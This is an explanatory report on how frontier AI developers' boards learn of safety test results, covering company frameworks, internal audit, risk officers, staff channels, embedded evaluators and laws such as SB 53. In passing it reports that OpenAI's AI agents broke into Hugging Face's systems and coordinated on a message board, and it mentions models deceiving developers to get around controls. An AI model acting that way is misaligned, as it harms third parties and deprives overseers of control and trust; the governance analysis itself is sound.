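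Company leaders run these councils, although the names can give the impression that directors are involved. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, and DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. The councils are closer to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to its board committee. Their members can interpret a test far better than most directors, but they also work for the business that wants to release the model.

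At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the board's Audit and Compliance Committee oversees major risks, from accounting to privacy. In 2024 the investor Trillium Asset Management proposed adding AI explicitly to the committee's charter, but the board opposed the proposal and shareholders rejected it. Directors may still discuss AI often, but the change would have made someone responsible for bringing it to them.

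The framework doesn't require the councils to send Alphabet's directors anything. A council could approve a model over its testers' objections without the board hearing of the objections. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, is likely to be the directors' main source on the councils' decisions, since those decisions also pass through Google's management.

### Microsoft's executive officers

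Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff test a model before and after adding safeguards. They send the documentation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, with a recommendation on whether Microsoft can deploy the model safely. The officers or delegates make the final decision.

A director would want to see the package, which contains an account of the model's abilities without safeguards, the effect of the safeguards, and an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. But the framework doesn't require the executives to pass it on to the board. The framework is subject to "board oversight" and internal audit, but it doesn't specify what the board should see.

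The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board oversees the company's responsible AI policies and programmes. A committee that reviews a programme once or twice a year, rather than individual test results, could correctly conclude that the company has a sound process and never learn that one model barely passed.

Internal audit gives Microsoft's directors a better chance of learning whether executives' summaries of safety tests are fair. Auditors could sample deployment decisions, compare the summaries with the original test documents and report to the board. Employees can also report concerns about the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether auditors have examined a safety evaluation or whether any employee's concern about one has reached a director.

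### Meta's decision-makers

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sorts models by the risk that they would enable a catastrophe. Meta would stop developing a model in the critical category and would not release one in the high category unless safeguards reduced the risk. Researchers inside and outside the company contribute to the assessment, and senior decision-makers review it. The framework doesn't give the board a role in this process.

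Meta's board has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, which could ask for the safety assessments. Meta does not disclose whether it does. Mark Zuckerberg both chairs the board and runs the company, so a manager who took a result to the committee against his wishes would take a considerable risk.

Meta has a much stronger arrangement for privacy, because a regulator insisted on it. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the company, then called Facebook, and required it to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Only that committee can remove the company's privacy compliance officers. An outside assessor also reports to the committee every quarter, and Zuckerberg can't edit the assessor's report.

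Little in that design is specific to privacy, so a similar committee could receive results on hacking or biological weapons from an evaluator whom Zuckerberg couldn't remove. Meta accepted the privacy committee in a settlement that also cost it $5 billion, which suggests that founder-controlled companies don't readily adopt such arrangements on their own.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), written when the company was still independent, planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It didn't explain who would decide on a release or what directors would receive. It noted that employees could raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, which gave them a documented route to the authorities but not to the board.

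In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, and SpaceX's directors became responsible for overseeing it. They must divide their attention between troubling results from language models and the company's rockets and satellite network, where a failure is visible within minutes. At least on paper, those results also have to pass through one more layer of management to reach the board.

The layers may make little difference in practice, because Elon Musk led xAI before the merger and also runs SpaceX. Directors who rely on him for information about AI would still have a single source. Joining a publicly traded company did improve oversight, because SpaceX must disclose material risks to investors, and US listing rules require it to have an audit committee of independent directors even though one person controls the company. The committee mainly oversees the accounts, and SpaceX hasn't disclosed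 whether this committee or any other receives xAI's safety results.

### How a study scored the companies' frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

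The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. On governance, which includes board oversight, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in the study. Weak governance commitments are harder to excuse by pointing to the immaturity of the science, because companies have known how to set up board committees for decades, even though nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well.

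Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and the median was zero. Anthropic scored only 25% on oversight by a board committee. It had put its effort into a management post, and a risk officer helps directors only if the officer can talk to them freely. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit.

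The scores are based on what companies commit to in documents rather than what they do, so a company that promised its directors monthly reports and never sent them would score well. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgment.

Since the study, Anthropic has rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has added a second framework and begun rewriting its first. Anthropic's new safety and risk committee might not raise the company's score, because Anthropic disclosed the committee in a securities filing but did not mention it in the policy.

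### The five companies compared

The entries for Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI draw on their 2025 frameworks.

| | Who decides on a result | Who informs the board, and of what | Board committee | How often, or on what trigger | Route to the board besides the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if low added risk is a major reason to proceed | The same two executives send the risk report, their decisions and staff feedback | Safety and risk committee; what it receives is not disclosed | After each risk report, every three to six months; quarterly on suspected violations; promptly on confirmed, serious ones | Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one director, who may be an executive |
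| Google | Internal councils | Not disclosed | Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee, for major risks in general | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Not disclosed | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, for AI policies and programmes | Not disclosed | Internal audit; its use for safety evaluations is not disclosed |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | Not disclosed | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, for risk in general | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for safety evaluations |
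| xAI (SpaceX) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

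## Reporting lines that do not run through the chief executive

At most AI developers, outsiders can't tell whether directors have any source of safety results besides the chief executive. A board can create another source by giving someone else a reporting line to the board. A reporting line determines whom a person answers to and informs, including who can hire, pay and dismiss them. The board could give one to a senior risk officer, internal auditors, ordinary employees or outside evaluators. These people have access to different information, and how freely they speak depends partly on who controls their job or contract.

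### The three lines model

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the three lines model, which large companies commonly use to divide the work of managing risk. The first line is the teams that make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line gives those teams specialist help, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and tells the board whether the company is managing its risks properly. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of the three lines and are more independent than any of them.

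At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the engineers who build its safeguards would be in the first line, and the safety team that checks their work would be in the second. Suppose the engineers report that a safeguard blocks nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, and the safety team then finds a way around it that often works. Internal auditors would check whether the safety team ran every test the company's framework required and whether the summary for management mentioned the successful method, but they wouldn't repeat the attack themselves.

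The engineers and the safety team usually both report to the chief executive, who can settle a disagreement between them before directors know about it. Auditors can tell the board about such disagreements.

Schuett writes that most listed companies have adopted the model and that it is especially popular in finance, though it has critics. The model fits AI developers imperfectly because the field is small. A researcher who helped the engineers design a safeguard may also have to test it, and may be slow to report that it fails.

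### A risk officer who answers to the board

A chief risk officer, or at an AI developer a chief safety officer, normally runs the second line. The officer sees test results within days and knows which staff disagree about them. An officer with direct access to the board can send directors papers that the chief executive hasn't edited and can meet directors without the chief executive present. Directors then get an expert's judgment as well as the scores. For example, the officer might tell them that a model passed every required test but the tests were too easy.

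An officer's direct access to the board does little good if the chief executive hires the officer, sets their bonus and can dismiss them. An officer who contradicts the chief executive may be dismissed before the next board meeting. A board can prevent this by requiring a committee of independent directors to approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. The rule on dismissal is the most useful, because it ensures that directors hear about a serious dispute before the officer leaves. Financial incentives are harder to control at an AI developer, where senior staff often hold shares that a successful launch could make much more valuable.

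An officer who helps make decisions is a poor critic of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves risk reports and release decisions together with the chief executive, so an officer who told directors that a release was a mistake would be criticising their own decision. An officer who only makes recommendations can more easily report that the chief executive rejected one. But taking away the officer's vote also takes away their power to stop a bad release without waiting for the board.

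The board can also end up relying on a new single source. If every safety result reaches directors through the risk officer, they will miss whatever the officer misunderstands or leaves out because it is embarrassing.

The nearest evidence on whether these reporting lines matter comes from banks in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies, based partly on how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses.

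These studies don't establish that the reporting line caused the difference. Banks chose their own arrangements, and a cautious board might both give its risk officer a direct line and keep the bank away from risky mortgages. Banks also differ from AI developers. A bank can count its bad loans, and its regulators examine it regularly, while AI developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Share returns measure only what investors lost. The studies are a reason to expect some benefit from a direct line, but they can't be used to estimate the size of that benefit at an AI company.

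### Internal audit

Internal auditors report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee, and are meant to have access to everything they need. They tell directors whether, in their judgment, the company's controls work, and give examples. An auditor might compare the test team's records for the last six models with the summaries that executives received, and tell the committee that two summaries left out a serious doubt. Directors who see only the summaries can't discover this themselves.

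The head of the team, often called the chief audit executive, proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan. Under ordinary professional practice, the board or its audit committee also approves this person's appointment, pay and removal. A chief executive who wants to remove the head auditor therefore has to explain why to the directors the auditor reports to.

Schuett argues for internal audit because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, companies struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use, and the risks are hard to assess. Developers also didn't seem to follow the best practices in risk management established in other industries. Internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that internal audit may not be enough, but argues that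 developers shouldn't skip such an obvious first step.

The evidence Schuett cites comes from other industries, where studies have linked internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link may exist because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors. The findings on fraud may also not apply to AI, because fraud is easier to define than a dangerous capability in a model. Most of the developers' frameworks that SaferAI scored don't involve internal audit, so the AI industry has little experience with it.

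Gomez and colleagues described in December 2025 how a developer could set up such a team. They distinguish audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. These audits differ considerably in cost and in how long their findings stay useful.

| What auditors examine | Example | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour | Quickly | High | High |
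| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, escalation and powers to overrule a decision | Slowly | Low | Low |

A governance audit would show directors whether they are getting the right information, and it is the cheapest option. Such an audit at OpenAI in early 2026 might have found that staff lacked clear rules on which behaviour to escalate. OpenAI began writing those rules only after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Auditors probably wouldn't have spotted the agents' message board, because they examine samples and usually arrive months later.

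Audits are difficult to time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so about three would occur between annual audits. They consider quarterly audits, rapid reviews of a single problem and continuous checking, but more frequent audits take more of the safety team's time. A developer could review its escalation rules once a year and compare a sample of test summaries with the original records after each major release.

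The shortage of qualified people is probably the most serious practical objection. Someone who can tell whether a model was hiding its abilities could also earn a great deal building models. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, with an employee heading the audit and bringing in outside specialists when needed. The head can see the most sensitive material, while the specialists see only what their task requires, perhaps in a secure room or for a limited time. Governance audits need fewer specialists, because an experienced auditor from a bank can check whether a required report reached the board.

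Gomez and colleagues rate a full audit programme, covering models, systems and governance, as the most expensive option. Cost is a weaker objection to auditing governance alone. A company can start there and add model and system audits as its models become more dangerous.

An audit can also reassure directors too much. Even if the required tests are useless, an auditor may correctly find that staff ran them all. Directors who hear "audit found no problems" may then stop asking about the tests. Auditors can reduce this risk by stating what they didn't examine alongside their conclusion, and directors can ask someone else whether the tests were any good.

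Schuett also warns that senior management can capture internal audit, meaning that auditors come to serve the managers they are supposed to check. Managers seldom need to threaten anyone, because auditors rely on their cooperation every day, may hope for a job on one of their teams, and learn which findings lead to unpleasant meetings. The risk is especially high in founder-led companies, where staff may see questioning the founder's decisions as disloyal. Board approval of the chief audit executive's pay protects that person from management pressure, but it does little for a junior auditor who hopes to join the research team.

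### A staff channel to directors

Employees notice problems that no auditor has planned to look for. A researcher may know that a colleague stopped a test early, or that a slide for the board lists a problem as "fixed" while engineers are still working on it. A staff reporting channel lets the researcher tell a director, or someone who works for the board, without asking a manager first.

If the company's lawyers read complaints and pass on the ones they consider serious, management still decides which complaints directors see. A law firm hired by the independent directors, or the head of internal audit, would be a safer recipient. Anthropic's policy does not specify who presents the quarterly update on complaints to the board.

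Employees have the least protection of all the people who might inform a board. A manager can dismiss them, give them dull work or leave them out of the next project. Anonymity helps less than it might seem to, because an executive can often guess who reported a test result if only six people saw it.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers when it announced its programme of outside assessors in November 2026. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports the company's stated reason, which was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had worked closely on an outside review of the Hugging Face incident. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to discuss a safety problem with anyone outside their team. A written right to contact a director about safety, with a promise that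 doing so never counts as improper sharing, would reduce that hesitation. Some laws protect employees who report certain risks, but a company can offer wider protection than the law requires.

Staff reports to the board also include second-hand claims, as Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors did. A board that receives a complaint needs an investigator who doesn't answer to the executive concerned. Internal auditors are well suited to this, which is a good reason to set up the staff and internal audit channels together.

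Employees can't correct what directors have been told unless they know what it was. Some Anthropic employees can check because they see the complete risk reports. At a company where only executives see the board's papers, a tester might never learn that a caveat was left out of them.

If a safety committee meets a few members of the test team every quarter, without executives, staff don't have to decide whether a concern is worth risking their careers before they raise it, and attending doesn't mark anyone as a complainer. OpenAI promised in 2024 that its committee would have regular contact with safety and security staff. Such contact works best if the committee chooses whom to meet, because a manager would tend to pick people who present the work well.

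### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can compare one company with another, and their careers don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill the way employees' careers do. But they know only what the company shows them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that developers often give evaluators limited model access, information and time.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

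In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators "employee-like access". On October 5 both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

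Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The team can't share what it learns even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

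*Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that OpenAI signed up four organisations in November. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests for unintended behaviour, and Goodfire examines what happens inside models. METR works at both companies, but on very different terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
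|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would reveal it | Six people for four months; models, periods and staff that OpenAI has agreed to | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
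| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sample records and intermediate versions of the model from that run | Publishes independently, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of tests for unintended behaviour | Six weeks on site with selected models, records and researchers | Publishes findings, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI |
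| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which the published account doesn't define | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The reported terms for METR at Anthropic include redactions but no right to request a delay. A delay of a few weeks may be reasonable if a report describes a security flaw that engineers are still fixing. It would do more harm if it postponed a warning until after a release, unless the directors had already received the full report.

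OpenAI also restricts its assessors' contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore couldn't discuss concerns about management with Apollo without the company being told of the contact. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a doubtful test more frankly than they would in a report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

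Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad. Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a security concern was genuine.

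thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That question probably matters more to directors than any single test. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists checking commitments among the things an evaluator working inside a company can do, and METR's terms there let it publish on the company's practices.

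### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A firm with that much at stake has a reason to keep its client happy, even if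 nobody asks it to soften a finding.

An evaluator that works for free can still lose its access. Anthropic gives newer partners less freedom, and those at the lowest of its three levels, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. An evaluator that hopes to reach a higher level may not want to begin with a harsh report.

Boards could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators themselves. The audit committee of a listed American company already appoints and pays the firm that checks the accounts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has part of this power for safety reviews, since it can reject the outside reviewers the company chooses for its risk reports. A board committee could also control the budget and length of the evaluators' contract, so that an executive couldn't end an assessment after an unwelcome finding.

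### Whether evaluators can report to directors

The reported terms of the two programmes give evaluators no clear right to take findings directly to the board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings "to the company and to the public". "The company" could include its directors, but the employees who arranged the assessment would normally see the findings first and decide whether to pass them on to the directors. Anthropic wrote in September that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

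Directors can read a public report without going through the chief executive. But that report may be redacted, and it may come out after the release it concerns. Directors might also learn nothing from Transluce about a model that OpenAI uses only internally, even though such a model was behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

Companies redact reports mainly to keep information from competitors and criminals. This is a poor reason to withhold that information from directors, who have a legal duty to protect the company's secrets. A clause in the evaluator's contract could require the full report to go to a committee of independent directors and let them question the evaluator without executives present. Evaluators could then tell directors what they had asked to see but had not received. The clause would cost the company almost nothing.

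Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Directors who can delay a release can give findings that influence, so evaluators have good reason to want those directors to read them.

Critics also doubt that a small team can examine a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with employee-level access will also have as many documents to read as employees do, and will spend most of their time keeping up. Directors should therefore treat a clean report as covering only what the evaluators had time to read. The objection is weaker when evaluators find a problem, because even a small sample can show that something is wrong.

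### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a second source can add to a company's own account. Anthropic said in the report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). After reading the public report, a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

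METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In November it estimated that they were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain.

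The August report and the November estimate measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explained that METR also had later evidence, including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The November figure alone doesn't prove that the August report was wrong, and METR's separate review of that report is more direct evidence.

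The choice of data can change a conclusion without anyone stating a false figure. For example, in its published account of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR estimated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Directors who saw only the lower number would have no obvious reason to ask which models Anthropic left out.

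METR criticized Anthropic's public report, but the directors receive a version without the cuts made for publication, together with comments from staff, so the criticism doesn't show that management misled the board. METR could give the directors a second estimate from people who had seen internal data and had no product to launch. The estimate was relevant to a real decision because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

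Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. These are serious reasons not to publish the evidence, but they apply much less to showing it to Anthropic's own directors, who could then check METR's reasoning in a way the public can't.

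An earlier review shows how much work this checking takes. To review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review described. Few part-time directors could ask management two dozen detailed questions about one section of a report, but directors could read the answers an evaluator had obtained.

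### Distrust and candour

The main objection to all these channels is that they may damage the most important one. A chief executive who knows that the head of safety talks privately to directors may stop inviting that person to early discussions, when plans are easiest to change. Managers may write less down. Directors may act on partial information they don't fully understand, and spend their time settling staff quarrels. The friendly-board argument predicts a similar effect, because an executive who expects trouble from directors has a reason to tell them less.

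Some of this would probably happen, particularly at first. But the board would mostly lose advice and informal talk, which the chief executive can freely withhold. An auditor or evaluator could still bring test records to the board, even if the chief executive didn't want to share them. The greater danger is that executives avoid tests that might produce bad results. Directors can guard against this by getting a list of planned tests in advance and asking about any that didn't take place.

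OpenAI's experience in 2023 also suggests that going without formal channels does not preserve trust. Its directors relied on a secret memo from Sutskever, which Altman had no chance to answer before they voted. Regular meetings between the directors and senior safety staff might have brought out the same complaints earlier and with much less disruption.

Private sessions cause less suspicion when they follow a schedule. If independent directors meet the head of safety alone at the end of every committee meeting, the chief executive has no reason to be suspicious of any one session. Sessions held only when something has gone wrong draw attention, and the head of safety may hesitate to ask for one. Directors should limit these sessions to questions of fact and judgment about safety. They should also let the chief executive respond before they act on what they hear, unless waiting would be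 dangerous.

Sending reports to both the board and the chief executive works well for test results, audits and outside evaluations. The chief executive can correct errors and isn't surprised, and the directors know that nobody has shortened the report before it reached them. Both should receive it at the same time. If the chief executive sees a draft first, a few days is enough to correct facts, and the final report should list the changes. Weeks of negotiation over wording could again let the chief executive filter what the board reads.

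This rule can't apply to a complaint about the chief executive, because sending them a copy would alert them and might expose the employee who made it. The complaint should go to an independent director, who can have someone outside management check the facts before deciding when to tell the chief executive.

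## Laws and agreements that require directors to be told

Boards can choose to set up reporting lines like these, but a chief executive who dislikes them can try to talk directors out of it. A few rules now limit that choice. California requires large AI developers to share certain staff complaints with directors. A European code of practice gives boards a role in overseeing severe risks, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that board committees would receive safety reports. None of the three requires management to show directors a test result before releasing a model. Much stricter rules apply to company accounts, mainly under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

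| | Whom it binds | What must reach directors | How often | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Certain staff reports and the company's responses | At least once each quarter | Employees can sue over the staff channel; the attorney general enforces the rules on frameworks |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Assurance that the company manages severe risks adequately | No set interval | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
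| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers whose models are developed or used in New York | No clear duty toward directors | – | A state financial regulator and the attorney general |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Reports from safety teams and from internal and external auditors | Not specified | Nobody |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Companies listed in the US | Auditors' findings and staff complaints about accounting | Auditors report before each year's audit report comes out | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the stock exchanges |

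### Published frameworks under SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million the previous year.

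Each of them must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside evaluators and the response to incidents. One is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The law doesn't specify those practices or mention the board here. A developer could comply by writing that the chief executive decides on releases and informs directors when appropriate.

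The governance item matters more once a company has written something specific, because the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework that the head of safety will send test results to a board committee ten days before each release, and management skips this step, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised nothing about its board risks no such penalty, so a cautious lawyer will advise keeping the passage vague. A company can also remove the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

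A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law doesn't require these audits, so directors can't count on an auditor to tell them if management ignored the framework.

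SB 53 requires companies to write documents that directors could use. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The law doesn't require anyone to send these summaries to the board, but a director who knows about them can ask management for them specifically.

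Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Because OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, the break-in would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A board that asked to see only the incidents its company reported to California could therefore miss a similar intrusion.

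### A researcher's report under SB 53

SB 53's one explicit duty toward directors is in its whistleblower provisions, which require a large developer to share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. The developer must give certain employees a way to make these disclosures anonymously inside the company. An employee can do so if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frameworks and reporting. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation.

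Suppose a researcher tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. The company's framework requires experts to run a second round of tests whenever automated scores exceed a certain level. A new model's scores exceed it, but a manager records the test as incomplete, skips the second round and clears the model for release. Without the second round, the researcher can't easily show a specific and substantial danger, but can still use the channel to report that the company has apparently failed to follow its own framework.

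The researcher files a report on January 5 through a web form that the company's lawyers run. The lawyers must post an update by early February. But the company could share reports with the directors on January 4 and not again until June 30, and still have shared them once each quarter, at least on a literal reading. The directors would then learn of the skipped tests almost six months after the researcher reported them, and probably long after the model's release.

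When the report arrives, directors should see both what the researcher wrote and the lawyers' response. The law refers to the disclosures themselves, so a company would struggle to defend sending only a count of complaints. Once directors have read the disclosures, they can ask for the original scores, which management had no duty to show them before.

Officers receive the same documents, so the chief executive will read the report too and may guess who wrote it. The law forbids retaliation against employees who take such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list directors, though a court might accept that a director is a person with authority over an employee. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence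 that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Suppose the researcher writes that the chief executive ordered the manager to skip the experts. When an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the report "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", but the company must still give it to everyone else on the board. The exception doesn't forbid the lawyers from showing the report to the chief executive or stop a general counsel who answers to the chief executive from running the investigation. If the researcher doesn't know who gave the order and accuses no one, the chief executive receives a copy as usual.

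The channel is open only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which probably leaves out an engineer who happens to see an altered slide. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Enforcement is also weak, because the $1 million penalty applies to the rules on frameworks and reporting, not to the staff channel. An employee can sue and recover legal fees, but will seldom know whether the directors received the report. Directors can check more easily by asking every quarter for all the reports, or for written confirmation that there were none.

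New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, appears to add no duty to inform boards. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, but the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

### The board's role in the EU code of practice

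The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely. A code of practice fills in the details. In its chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the work into four responsibilities and describe an arrangement that companies can adopt to meet the requirement:

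- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run research or products.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
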